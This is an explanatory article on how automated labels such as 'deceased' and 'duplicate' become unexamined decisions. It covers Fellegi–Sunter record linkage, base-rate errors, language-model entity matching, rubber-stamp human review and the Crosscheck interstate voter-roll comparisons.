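# Labels That Act as Decisions in Automated Systems: "Duplicate", "Deceased", "Ineligible"

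## How a label comes to act as a decision

Government agencies, banks and insurers keep records on millions of people. Much of the upkeep is sorting, such as marking an entry as a duplicate, a person as deceased or an applicant as ineligible, and computer systems do a large share of it. They store the result as a *label*, a category in the record with no degree of certainty attached. Quite often nobody has weighed the case, but other systems and the people who use them act on the label as if someone had.

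The Social Security Administration, the US agency that pays federal pensions and disability benefits, listed Adrienne Wells-Chapman as deceased in September 2025, according to WSB-TV's *Atlanta woman says Social Security Administration mistakenly declared her dead* (2026). Wells-Chapman, an Atlanta woman recovering from congestive heart failure, learned of the entry in hospital. She says that because of it she lost access to her bank account, her food assistance and her Medicaid cover (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and then received medical bills of $48,000 and $52,000. The agency mistakenly declares as many as 12,000 people dead each year, according to Kiplinger's *What Happens When Social Security Thinks You're Dead?* (2026). If the bank and the Medicaid office simply acted on the entry, as her account suggests, each produced a *hidden decision*: an outcome for a person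 that follows from a label by rule or habit, without anyone judging that person's case.

### From evidence to action

In an invented example, a pension agency receives a list of recent deaths. One line reads "Maria Keller, born 1948, died 3 March." The agency has a record for a Maria Keller born on 12 April 1948 and needs to know whether both entries describe the same woman. Deciding which records refer to the same person is called *record linkage*, or entity resolution in computer science. A *false match* treats records of two different people as one person's, and a *missed match* treats one person's records as belonging to two. Even a correct match doesn't establish that the pensioner is dead, because the list itself may be wrong.

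A program compares the two entries field by field and produces a *score*, a number expressing how strongly the evidence supports a category. The standard method for records is the Fellegi–Sunter rule, which weighs each agreement and disagreement between fields. The score already leaves out the reasons behind it. A common name with a matching birth year and a rare name with a mistyped date might both score 0.93, though a person trying to settle the two cases would look for different things.

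A label appears only once someone has set a *threshold*, the score above which the system assigns it. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains this for logistic regression, a common scoring method that outputs a number between 0 and 1. A separate rule turns that number into a yes or a no. Lowering the threshold typically gives fewer missed cases and more false positives. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) notes that moving the threshold can change the label on the same record. Maria Keller, for example, is labeled deceased at a threshold of 0.90 but not at 0.95, on the same evidence.

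The right threshold depends on what will happen to her. If the score is the probability p that she has died, W is the harm of acting wrongly, and M is the harm of failing to act when she has died, then the average harm is (1 − p) × W from acting and p × M from not acting. Acting therefore does less harm when p is greater than W / (W + M). Stopping a living woman's pension might do nineteen times the harm of paying a dead woman's for a few months, which puts the threshold at 0.95. Mistakenly sending a letter to ask whether she is well does little harm, perhaps a tenth of M, which puts the threshold at about 0.09. Her score of 0.93 is high enough to send the letter but too low to stop her pension.

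In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), the statistician Frank Harrell objects that classification merges a prediction with a choice about the costs of error. Whoever receives the category inherits that choice, which someone else made, possibly for another purpose. He adds that the best response to a middling probability is often "no decision; get more data". In record linkage, that response is *clerical review*, in which a person examines record pairs too uncertain to settle automatically.

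The label doesn't record how far a score was from the threshold, so scores of 0.901 and 0.999 both become "deceased". *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss in *AI agents*, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools and acting on the results. When one component passes its result to the next as a filled-in field, a near-tie looks the same as a confident choice. The paper calls this confidence laundering, because a tidy field seems to have passed a validation that never took place.

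Software needs definite values, and some categories are clear-cut. Harrell accepts bare labels for tasks such as reading printed letters by machine, where each character has one right answer and a repeat of the test would give nearly the same result. Death seems just as clear-cut, but the agency's program works only from two lines of text. Two women called Maria Keller, both born in 1948, would give it the same text although only one of them has died. Harrell's test is whether individuals with identical inputs can easily have different outcomes. Here they can, which counts against a bare label.

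Next the agency stores the word in a status field. The date of the comparison, the source list and the threshold are lost unless the database has room for them. If the list's compiler later removes the entry, the status stays the same until somebody changes it. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the automated benefits systems of Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail of the facts and law behind each small determination, so a reviewer had no record to check.

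The pension agency then sends its statuses to a bank and a health insurer, and so becomes their *upstream system*, the one that produced a label which others use. They receive the label without the question it answered, so "this line resembles our record closely enough to look into" becomes "she is dead". Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey of how doubt passes or fails to pass between software components, that a later component can take a local assessment for ground truth when nobody has stated its scope. They also argue that oversight by people further along cannot restore a signal that an interface between components has dropped. A correction at the pension agency helps Maria Keller at the bank only if someone has arranged for corrections to reach the bank too.

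A rule at the bank freezes any account whose status is "deceased". The freeze is an *adverse action*, a step against a person, such as stopping a benefit or cancelling a registration. The rule may be wrong even when the label is correct. Citron found that between September 2004 and April 2007 programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One of them refused Medicaid to people with breast or cervical cancer who earned or owned more than a set amount, although neither federal nor state law allowed such a limit.

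Only an appeal remains, and the person with the least information has to bring it. In practice the label often works as a *rebuttable presumption*, a rule that treats a fact as true until the affected person produces evidence against it. Citron describes people whom a system had wrongly listed as owing child support. They never received notice, and courts entered default judgments against them. Those who do get a hearing may face an officer who presumes that computers rarely err. In a later presentation under the same title, *Technological Due Process* (2009), Citron said that the person often cannot find out whether a defective algorithm, wrong facts or both produced the ruling. That makes it hard to know what evidence to bring.

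### How an accurate check produces a half-wrong list

Suppose an agency checks the records of 1,000,000 people, 1,000 of whom have the status it is looking for. The share of a population that has the status is the *base rate*, here 0.1%. The check finds 99% of the people who have the status and wrongly labels 0.1% of everyone else.

It therefore labels 990 people correctly. It also labels 0.1% of the other 999,000, or 999 people, so slightly more than half of the 1,989 labels are wrong.

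The agency could still truthfully call the check 99.9% accurate, because it sorted 998,991 of the million records correctly. A check that labelled nobody would have sorted slightly more correctly, 999,000. Harrell uses nearly the same example, with 1,000 patients among a million healthy people, to show how little we learn from the proportion of correct classifications when a condition is rare.

The general formula, with b for the base rate, f for the share of true cases found and w for the share of others wrongly labelled, is:

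share of labels that are correct = (b × f) / (b × f + (1 − b) × w)

The share of labels that are correct depends on how common the status is in the population. If one person in ten has the status, the same check produces 99,000 correct labels and 900 wrong ones, so 99% are right. If one in 10,000 has it, the check produces 99 correct labels and about 1,000 wrong ones, so 9% are right. An agency that tests a check on a group of likely cases and then runs it on everybody will get a much higher share of wrong labels than it did in the test. The classifier in *Optimizing Decision Boundaries*, an online tutorial, shows a similar effect: it correctly clears 99.6% of the cases without the condition, yet only 54.7% of its positive labels are right.

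A higher threshold produces fewer wrong labels but also finds fewer true cases. If a stricter version of the million-record check wrongly labelled only 0.01% of people without the status, but found 90% of the true cases instead of 99%, the list would hold 900 correct labels and about 100 wrong ones. It would also miss 100 true cases instead of ten.

### Finding, prompt to check, decision

The half-wrong list may be very good for deciding whom to telephone, since it cuts a million records down to 1,989 and leaves out only ten true cases. But if an agency cuts off everyone on the list, it harms the 999 people who were listed by mistake.

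A label can be a *finding*, a conclusion about a fact, which may be true or false and doesn't determine what should happen. It can be a *prompt to check*, a reason to look at a case, which is useful even if it is often wrong. Or it can be a *decision*, which determines what happens to the person. The stored word is the same in all three uses. Xia and colleagues draw a similar line between diagnosis, where a signal helps someone rank or inspect cases, and control, where it directly determines the next step. They observe that the role depends on how the signal is used on a given occasion, so it can change while the signal stays the same.

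In 1988, Congress amended the Privacy Act of 1974, in title 5 of the U.S. Code, to try to stop labels from acting as decisions in computer matching programs, in which agencies compare their records. Under the amendment, which Congress revised in 1990, an agency may not suspend, reduce or end a person's federal benefit, or take other adverse action, as a result of a match until it has independently verified the information. Verification means investigating the specific facts, such as whether the person had access to a bank balance that the match turned up. The agency must also send the person its findings and wait until the time to contest them has run out, which is 30 days where no other period applies. There are exceptions, one for threats to public health or safety and another where an agency's board has high confidence in information limited to identity and benefits paid.

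A prompt becomes a decision most directly when the next rule applies without a check. Citron's example is the Federal Parent Locator Service, which compares databases to find parents who owe child support and notifies state agencies of the matches. Federal law then requires the states to take expedited action to collect. A misidentified parent can appeal, but that parent is the first person with a reason to examine the match, and a support order may already exist by then.

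A label can also come to act as a decision when a reviewer approves it without really checking it. Reviewing 1,989 labels at half an hour each would take one person about six months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that having a person approve each case degrades into rubber-stamping under high volume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. The report calls this an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Rejecting a label usually takes more work than approving it, because the reviewer has to find out what is true instead of clicking once. There is also some evidence that people intervene in the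 wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

An official assurance that a person has the final say is therefore weak evidence that a person actually decides. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines one such assurance, in a public register of government algorithms, about a tool called Avola that supports caseworkers. It calls the promise "a comforting but shaky reassurance", since caseworkers may regard the tool as simply implementing the law and defer to it. The paper analyses how the safeguard could fail but does not document a failure. A better test is what reviewers do. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, judges whether oversight is merely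 nominal partly by how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations. In the million-record example, reviewers who did their job would reject about half the labels. If they rejected only 2%, a label meant to prompt a review would in effect be the decision.

### Four questions about any label

The same questions apply to a death file, a voter roll and a fraud check:

1. What did the system measure?
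2. What did others take the label to mean?
3. Who had to disprove it?
4. What happened to the errors?

The first question is what comparison the system made, with what threshold and on what date. The second is how far the label's meaning had changed by the time somebody acted on it. In Wells-Chapman's case, the first has no public answer. "I don't know how it's showing deceased on this record," an agency representative told her in a recorded call. The entry may have come from a computer match or a clerk's mistake. By the time others acted on it, the entry was being treated as fact, and she lost things that a dead person would no longer need.

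After Social Security mistakenly declared a woman dead, she had to disprove it herself. She contacted the agency repeatedly without success, according to WSOC TV's *Woman loses benefits after Social Security mistakenly declares her dead* (2026).

The fourth question covers whether anyone counts the errors, whether corrections reach the copies, and who pays until the errors are fixed. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* sorts welfare systems by who pays for a false label. They range from systems where the state pays, through excess spending, to systems where the recipient pays, through suspended benefits, repayment demands and penalties. Wells-Chapman's hospital bills put her at the recipient's end. The Social Security Administration told WSB-TV that it was looking into her case but that privacy law prevented it from discussing it.

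## The Fellegi–Sunter rule for matching records, and the errors it leaves

Maria Keller's score of 0.93 could come from a calculation more than fifty years old. Around 1960 the geneticist Howard Newcombe and his collaborators showed how to weigh the evidence that two records describe the same person. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter built a theory on that work. Many linkage systems are still based on their theory, according to *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (Haque and Mengersen, 2020).

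### Working out the weights

The method compares two records one field at a time. Each field needs two probabilities:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It falls short of 1 because clerks mistype dates and people move house.
- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, in other words by coincidence.

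*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) explains that birth year is a useful field because two records of the same person almost always share it and two strangers rarely do. Sex is a poor field because about half of all pairs of strangers share it.

Each field adds log2(m/u) to the pair's total if it agrees, or log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative, if it disagrees. Because the logarithm is base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the records describe the same entity.

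Suppose now that the death list and the pension file both carry postcodes, and that Maria Keller's postcodes differ. With invented values of m and u, the sum looks like this:

| Field | m | u | Comparison | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | agrees | +9.9 |
| First name | 0.95 | 0.01 | agrees | +6.6 |
| Birth year | 0.98 | 0.02 | agrees | +5.6 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | disagrees | −2.3 |
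| Total | | | | +19.8 |

The postcode disagreement lowers the score by only 2.3 points because one true pair in five disagrees on postcode. A disagreement on birth year would have lowered it by 5.6 points, since only one true pair in fifty disagrees on birth year.

A total of 19.8 means that this pattern is about 885,000 times as likely if the entries describe one woman as if they describe two. The probability that they describe one woman also depends on how many pensioners the agency has. If it has 70,000 and the dead woman is one of them, the odds that any particular pensioner is her start at about 1 to 70,000. Multiplying by 885,000 gives odds of 12.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. With a million pensioners, the same total would give a probability of 0.47, because more strangers might share her name and birth year.

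Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are conditionally independent, meaning that among true pairs, and separately among pairs of strangers, agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely. Real fields often break this condition. If the agency added sex to the comparison, with m at 0.99 and u at 0.5, the total would rise by about one point and the probability to 0.96, past the 0.95 at which stopping the pension seemed justified. But nearly everyone called Maria is a woman, so the extra field adds almost no evidence.

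People linking records seldom have a set of known matches to estimate m and u from. Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, describe the usual alternative, the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with guessed values of m and u, uses them to calculate each pair's probability of being a match, re-estimates m and u from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stabilise.

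### Two thresholds and three outcomes

Fellegi and Sunter put two thresholds on the total. The system links the pairs above the upper threshold and treats the pairs below the lower one as non-links. Pairs in between go to clerical review.

They also proved that this rule is, in one sense, the best possible. An organisation first decides how often it will tolerate linking different people's records and how often it will tolerate missing a true pair. Among all rules that keep to those two rates, theirs sends the fewest pairs to review. Linking a given pattern of agreements brings in true pairs in proportion to m and false ones in proportion to u. An organisation that links the patterns with the highest ratio of m to u therefore captures as many true pairs as it can before it reaches its limit on false links. The same reasoning, starting from the lowest ratios, picks out the non-links.

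The theorem holds only if m and u are right, and it doesn't cover reviewers' mistakes. Its error rates can also mislead because they are per pair. Comparing 1,000 deaths with 70,000 pensioners makes 70 million pairs, of which at most 1,000 are true matches. A rule that links only one in 100,000 non-matching pairs would still produce about 700 false links.

In practice, people set the thresholds by judgment. Kamat and Gutman call the choice subjective and say that linkers look through pairs by hand or compare the quality of the results at several thresholds.

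Clerical review is slow, but *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto gold standard for judging a linkage, partly because reviewers can use information the software doesn't have, such as address histories. Records with several plausible partners take the longest to review. The paper measures this ambiguity with an effective number of candidates, which is close to 1 when one candidate is much more likely than the others and reaches 3 when three are equally likely.

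To test the effect of reviewing fewer pairs, Lam and colleagues used 50,000 historical records whose true matches they knew, which gave about 478,000 candidate pairs. Reviewing about 7% of the pairs instead of 23% roughly doubled the error in the estimated overall match rate. The estimates worsened most in the middle of the score range, where matches and non-matches mix. The smaller review still covered some 33,000 pairs and was only meant to estimate how often the software was right, whereas an agency that wants to settle each doubtful case has to review all of them.

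So the review band is an obvious thing to cut, but removing it adds errors. Suppose 400 pairs fall between the two thresholds, with match probabilities spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 200 are true matches. A single cut-off at 0.5 links the upper 200 pairs, 60 of which are not matches, and rejects the lower 200, 60 of which are. A cut-off at 0.9 avoids the false links but misses all 200 true matches, and one at 0.1 creates 200 false links.

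OpenSanctions combines sanctions lists and similar registers from 45 jurisdictions. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested its matching program at a cut-off of 0.15, set low because analysts check the proposed matches. The program found 99.4% of the true matches, but about one in six of the pairs it declared a match was wrong. This setting is sensible when analysts review the output, but a bank that treated the same output as final would mistake many people for someone else.

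False links can also score above the middle band. The same program gave a score of 0.98 to two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, who have different national identity numbers and different fathers. No reasonable upper threshold would have sent that pair to a reviewer. Common names cause errors wherever a system relies on them, as Crosscheck did when it compared voter rolls between US states.

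### How chains of links merge strangers

The rule classifies each pair of records separately, but an agency usually wants one profile per person. The simplest way to build profiles is to group all records connected by matches. If record A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one profile, even if A and C were never compared.

*Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) uses restaurants to show how records can be wrongly merged. One record lists a Sakura Sushi with an address and telephone number in Portland, another lists one with an address and number in Seattle, and a third contains only the name. The third record scores 0.91 against the Portland record and 0.88 against the Seattle record because it has no other field that could disagree. Chaining the two links puts both restaurants into one profile.

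People's records can merge in the same way. An old form that reads "M. Keller, 1948" could match both Maria Keller and Martin Keller if they were born that year. If the system links both people's records to the form, Martin's death certificate can end up in Maria's profile. Samagra Vedika, which merges welfare records in the Indian state of Telangana, is exposed to this risk.

A false link does more damage when it joins larger groups. Linking two profiles of 50 records each by mistake creates 2,500 false pairs. Pavani and colleagues measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines *precision* (the share of declared matches that are right) and *recall* (the share of true matches found). On a benchmark of five million records, chaining the links cut F1 from 0.667 to 0.002.

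Chaining can also help. On a set of bibliographic references, where each work appears many times, it raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 by recovering matches that the direct comparisons had missed. The paper's rule of thumb is that chaining is safe when precision is above 0.9 beforehand. But in its own results on a set of place names, chaining lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.771 even though precision beforehand was 0.994.

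Pavani and colleagues propose comparing the ends of the chain. Each record first joins its single best match. Before two groups merge, the program picks up to three typical records from each and scores them against one another, and one clear conflict blocks the merger. On the place names, this raised F1 to 0.972. On the five million records, it only restored F1 to 0.667, its value before chaining, because half the links were already wrong.

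### Counting false links without knowing the truth

An organisation that has just linked two files usually can't tell how many of its links are wrong, because it would already have used any reliable identifier to do the linking. Haque and Mengersen point out that reviewers are expensive and can't always identify the correct link.

Linking programs can estimate how many of their accepted links are false by adding up each link's probability of being false. Ten links that each have a 0.9 probability of being correct should contain one false link on average. The estimate is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate.

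Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, devised a check that works with any linking program. They generate invented records that imitate the larger of the two files, about a tenth as many as it contains, and add them to it. Then they run the linkage as usual. An invented record belongs to nobody, so every link to one must be false. The number of such links shows how readily the program links strangers:

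estimated share of false links = (links to invented records × size of larger file / number of invented records) / links between real records

Suppose the larger file has 10,000 records, and the researchers add 1,000 invented ones. If the program makes 2,000 links between real records and 20 links to invented ones, then about 200 of the 2,000 links, or 10%, are probably false.

They tested this on an Italian household survey in which an identifier reveals the true matches. The comparison fields were weak: sex, birth year, region, marital status and education. FastLink, a program that extends the Fellegi–Sunter model, produced links of which 70% were false. The program's own probabilities implied a share 57 percentage points too low, while the new method's estimate was 6 points too low. The new method did less well on a survey of older Americans, where it overstated FastLink's share of false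 links by 14 points. The program's own figure was too low by about the same amount.

The main application was to the Netherlands Perinatal Registry, which records births. Medical researchers had been linking siblings in it to study premature birth, without any identifier to confirm the links. Robach and her co-authors used three different programs to link first and second children in North Holland by the mother's date of birth, the children's dates of birth and the postcode. Each program linked about 65% of the records in the smaller file, and the estimated share of false links was 1% or less.

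That is good evidence that the links in this sample are mostly right. It doesn't show how many true pairs the programs missed among the remaining 35%, since the method detects only false links. The sample was also narrow because, to get a manageable file, the researchers kept only complete records of mothers aged 20 to 45, of low socio-economic status and from the most common ethnic group. The 1% error rate may not hold for mothers from other ethnic groups or those whose records have gaps.

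### What the errors do to research, and to people

A false link attaches one person's outcome to another person's history. The two are normally unrelated, so false links weaken whatever relationship a researcher is looking for. Slawski (2025), in *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error*, calculates the size of this effect for a simple case in which one file holds people's background and whether they received a treatment, another holds the outcomes, and a share α of the links is wrong at random. A standard estimate is then (1 − α) times the true effect. If a training scheme raises earnings by 1,000 euros a year and 10% of links are wrong, the estimate will be 900 euros.

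Other arrangements are less predictable. When the treatment sits in the same file as the outcome, or alone in a separate file, the error depends on who tends to get the treatment, and Slawski shows that a small share of wrong links can bias the result substantially. A simulation by Robach, Hof and van de Wiel on the Italian survey also shows the size of the dilution. They planted an effect of 20. A linkage in which an estimated 39% of links were false recovered an effect of 12.2, while FastLink's linkage, with an estimated 75% false, recovered 1.8.

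Missed matches shrink the sample, and Kamat and Gutman warn that they can also bias it, because some groups of people are harder to link than others. A researcher who raises the threshold to remove false links tends to keep people with unusual details, according to Robach, Hof and colleagues (2026) in *Causal Record Linkage*. The estimate is then less diluted but describes an atypical group. The paper sets out conditions under which researchers can correct for this, and concludes that in some settings they should not make causal claims from linked data at all.

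Researchers have ways to correct for wrong links. Slawski's method treats the correctness of each link as missing data, estimates it, and adjusts the average accordingly. It doesn't need to establish which links are wrong, so it doesn't help Maria Keller, who needs to know whether the link to her record is wrong.

Some people are more likely than others to be in her position. The value of u for surnames in the table above, 0.001, is an average over all surnames. If Keller is ten times as common as the average surname, the correct probability is 0.56, but a program that uses the average will still report 0.93, so people with common names are falsely matched more often. Ritchie and Smith (2018) note in *Confidentiality and linked data* that the frequency of family names varies by place and over time, so a figure that suits one district can be wrong for the next. Some software corrects for this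 by giving each name its own frequency, as Lam and colleagues did in their test.

Systems are more likely to miss matches for people whose details change. To save computing time, most systems compare only records that already agree on something, a step called *blocking*. Ritchie and Smith give the example of blocking on family name, which can miss anyone who took a spouse's name on marriage. Names written in more than one alphabet also cause trouble. In nearly 4% of pairs in the OpenSanctions data, only one record has a Latin-script name.

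Missed matches can also deprive people of benefits. If an agency requires applicants to appear in a register, a missed match can make an eligible person look ineligible. An overall error rate doesn't show any of this, so Lam and colleagues recommend audits that oversample minority groups. Their budget version, with 7% of pairs reviewed, represented men and women less faithfully than the fuller version.

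### Matching by language model

A language model can compare two records without m or u probabilities. The developer writes out both as text and asks the model whether they describe the same person or thing.

In their published instructions for the OpenSanctions data, Smith and colleagues tell the model to look for conflicts rather than similarities, to treat variant spellings and missing fields as normal, and to return "positive" or "negative" with a short explanation. One version adds: "The DEFAULT is POSITIVE unless you find proof of difference." This rebuttable presumption of a match suits the OpenSanctions data, where 77% of the pairs do match. But given only the two original lines about Maria Keller, with no postcodes, a model that followed it would find no conflict and answer "positive".

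The results were strong. The table shows some of the matchers, using models without further training or worked examples. The last column is calculated from the paper's breakdown of right and wrong answers.

| Matcher | F1 | True matches missed | Non-matching pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' own program | 91.3% | 0.6% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8% | 0.7% | 13% |
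| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 8.0% | 3% |

F1 overstates how well every matcher performs here. A program that answered "same" to everything would score 87%, and a third of the pairs are true matches that follow automatically from a match an analyst had already made. The last column matters more to a person who has been mistaken for someone else. If only one pair in a hundred were a true match, GPT-4o's rates would give about 99 correct matches and 386 wrong ones in 10,000 pairs. There would probably be fewer wrong matches than this, because the non-matching pairs in this set are lookalikes and most pairs of strangers are easier to tell apart.

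The OpenSanctions set is unusual because it contains people. Most matching research uses a handful of older benchmarks, and the six in *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) cover products, software, electronics and academic citations. Language models don't always outperform simpler methods on these benchmarks. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compares a model with a simple rule that counts shared words, using product listings from the shops Abt and Buy. The rule reached an F1 of 0.950 and the model 0.948. Adding worked examples and guidance about product codes lowered the model's score to 0.914.

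Those tests also supply the candidate pairs. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026) requires each system to find the pairs itself before matching them, and its best result on the Abt and Buy listings is 0.872. Results on listings from Amazon and Google are much worse.

A language model doesn't supply a score unless someone asks for one. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) observes that such systems usually return only the label of the chosen candidate. Without a score, there can be no middle band, and so no way to pick out the cases a person should review.

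Some models can produce a score for each pair. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to output a number between 0 and 1. They then checked whether the numbers were *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 50 to 60% of pairs scored between 0.5 and 0.6 are matches. On average the scores were off by only 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the data. But nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1, even on data where the model made many mistakes. On the Abt and Buy products, the worst-calibrated part of the scale was off by 93 points. A review band based on such scores would contain few pairs and miss many of the errors.

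The other approach is to ask a chat model how confident it is. Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) did this for card payments in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*. Two models each saw a garbled payment description and about twenty candidate merchants, and either picked one, with a stated confidence, or answered that none fitted. The system accepted a label only when the models agreed and sent the rest to review, so it had the same three outcomes as Fellegi and Sunter's rule. Of 2,000 descriptions, it labelled 1,633 and left 367 for a person. Five of its 938 matches were wrong, compared with 46 of its 695 "no match" labels.

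Using the models' stated confidence helped with the matches but made the "no match" labels worse. The system changed any pick with confidence below a cut-off to "no match". When Huang and colleagues raised that cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90, wrong "no match" labels rose from 46 to 87. The stated confidence applied to the merchant the model had picked, and doubt about one candidate is poor evidence that the right one is absent. An agency would make the same mistake with people if it treated a low-confidence match as "not on the register".

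Language models might also take over the reviewer's job. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, asked three models to rate, from 0 to 10, whether another program's match decisions were correct. They measured how often a correct decision got a higher rating than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. When the models saw the program's decision, scores ranged from 0.87 down to 0.12, so some models often rated wrong decisions above right ones. The same models were far better at telling matches from non-matches when they saw only the two records, scoring 0.93 to 0.95 on medical terms and, in the best case, close to 1 on entries with distinctive names.

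The researchers also changed only the displayed decision, and ratings moved by more than two points in 53 to 99% of pairs. Some of that movement is appropriate, since a good reviewer should give a lower rating when a wrong decision replaces a correct one. The ratings also didn't consistently follow the label, so the drop in accuracy is better evidence of a problem. An organisation that uses a language model for clerical review would do better to give it the two records without the first system's verdict.

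## "Duplicate": matching voter rolls between US states

Americans register to vote with their state or county, and there is no national register. About one in ten moves each year, and many never tell their old election office, so their names stay on its list. Federal law requires most states to make a reasonable effort to remove people who have died or moved away. Officials have to compare lists that share no common identifier to find people who left for another state.

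The best-known attempt was the Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck, which the Kansas Secretary of State's office ran free of charge. According to MIT Election Lab's *Interstate voter registration data matching*, it began in 2005 with Kansas, Iowa, Missouri and Nebraska and grew to nearly 30 states. Each January, the states uploaded their voter lists, and staff in Kansas compared them. Each state then downloaded its own matches and handled them under its own laws.

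Crosscheck at first required first, middle and last names and date of birth to be identical, but later dropped the middle name. In 2013, Kris Kobach, then the Kansas Secretary of State, gave a presidential commission a presentation, *Interstate Voter Registration Data Crosscheck*, that reported 5,033,206 potential matches among 84.9 million records from 22 states. That total counts each pair twice, once for each state, so it represents about 2.5 million pairs.

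In its guide for participating states, Kansas warned of "false positives and not double votes", according to the public radio station KCUR. It recommended cancelling the older of two registrations with the same name and birth date only if the middle names were consistent and the last four digits of the Social Security numbers also matched.

In 2013, Crosscheck publicized a count of 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states. That phrase could mean two similar records, one person registered twice, or one person voting twice. Voting twice is a crime almost everywhere in the United States, but most states don't outlaw being registered twice, as the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit noted in *League of Women Voters of Ind v. Holli Sullivan* (2021).

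### Why strangers match

Suppose 500 people share a name and their birthdays are spread evenly over 50 years. There are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 ways to pair them and about 18,250 possible birth dates, so about seven pairs will share a full date of birth by chance. If half the people live in one state and half in another, three or four of those pairs will have one person in each state, and Crosscheck would report them as potential duplicates.

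The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, so a name shared by 5,000 people gives about 685 chance matches. Names also go in and out of fashion, which makes chance matches more common. If all 500 people were born within the same ten years, there would be 34 instead of seven, and if they were all born in one year there would be 342.

### How many people really vote twice

In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) used this arithmetic to estimate how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. For each combination of name and birth year in a commercial file of 126 million vote records, they counted the pairs of records that shared a birthday, subtracted the number expected by chance, and treated the excess as double votes.

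If 500 voters with the same name and birth year produced 350 pairs with the same birthday, about 342 would be coincidences and eight would be double votes. This calculation assumes that every birthday is equally likely, but more babies are born on weekdays, and women called June were often born in June. If such patterns raised the number of coincidences by only 2%, the estimate would fall from eight double votes to one. The researchers therefore modelled the birthdays for each first name. An earlier method that ignored changes in the popularity of names gives about 200,000 double votes on the same data, roughly ten times their estimate.

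They also left out records with a birthday on the first of a month, because clerks sometimes enter that date when they don't know the real one. An improbably high 14% of records had such a birthday. Kobach's presentation illustrates a potential match with two records for a John Public born on 1 January 1975, both of which this rule would have excluded.

The remaining 104 million records contained 763,133 matching pairs. The researchers estimated that about 21,700 of these were double votes and the other 97% were pairs of different people. Scaled up to the whole electorate, that is about 33,000 double votes, or one for every 4,000 voters.

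The estimate of double voting is probably still too high, because it assumes that every record of a vote is right. A television station once wrongly reported that Charles Jeter Jr., a North Carolina state representative, had voted in two states in 2004. His mother had signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old registration instead of her own. When Goel and colleagues compared poll books with electronic records in Philadelphia, they found that 1% of the people who had not voted were recorded as having voted. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about one double vote in 13,000. An error rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all the apparent double votes.

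### When the match is right and the cancellation is wrong

The researchers also obtained the list of 100,140 pairs of registrations that Crosscheck sent to Iowa before the 2012 election. For 34,900 of the pairs, both states had recorded the last four Social Security digits. Two strangers have a one in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so comparing them shows fairly reliably whether both registrations belong to the same person.

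| | Digits match (one person) | Digits differ (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Both registrations used to vote | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier registration used | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later or undated registration used | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither used | 14,008 | 3,178 |

About three quarters of the pairs were real duplicates. But of the 1,483 pairs in which both registrations had been used to vote, only seven were the same person. The base rates differ, since many people move and leave an old registration behind, but hardly anyone votes twice. A match is therefore good evidence that someone is registered twice but very poor evidence that they voted twice.

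If officials had cancelled the earlier registration in every pair with matching digits, they would have prevented seven double votes and impeded 2,542 apparently legitimate ones, or 363 for each double vote prevented. The same calculation for 2014 gives 224, and the paper's summary gives the ratio as about 300. The voters impeded really were registered twice, but they voted under the older registration. Some had moved away and come back. States also define the registration date differently, with some using the day a person first registered and others the day the record last changed.

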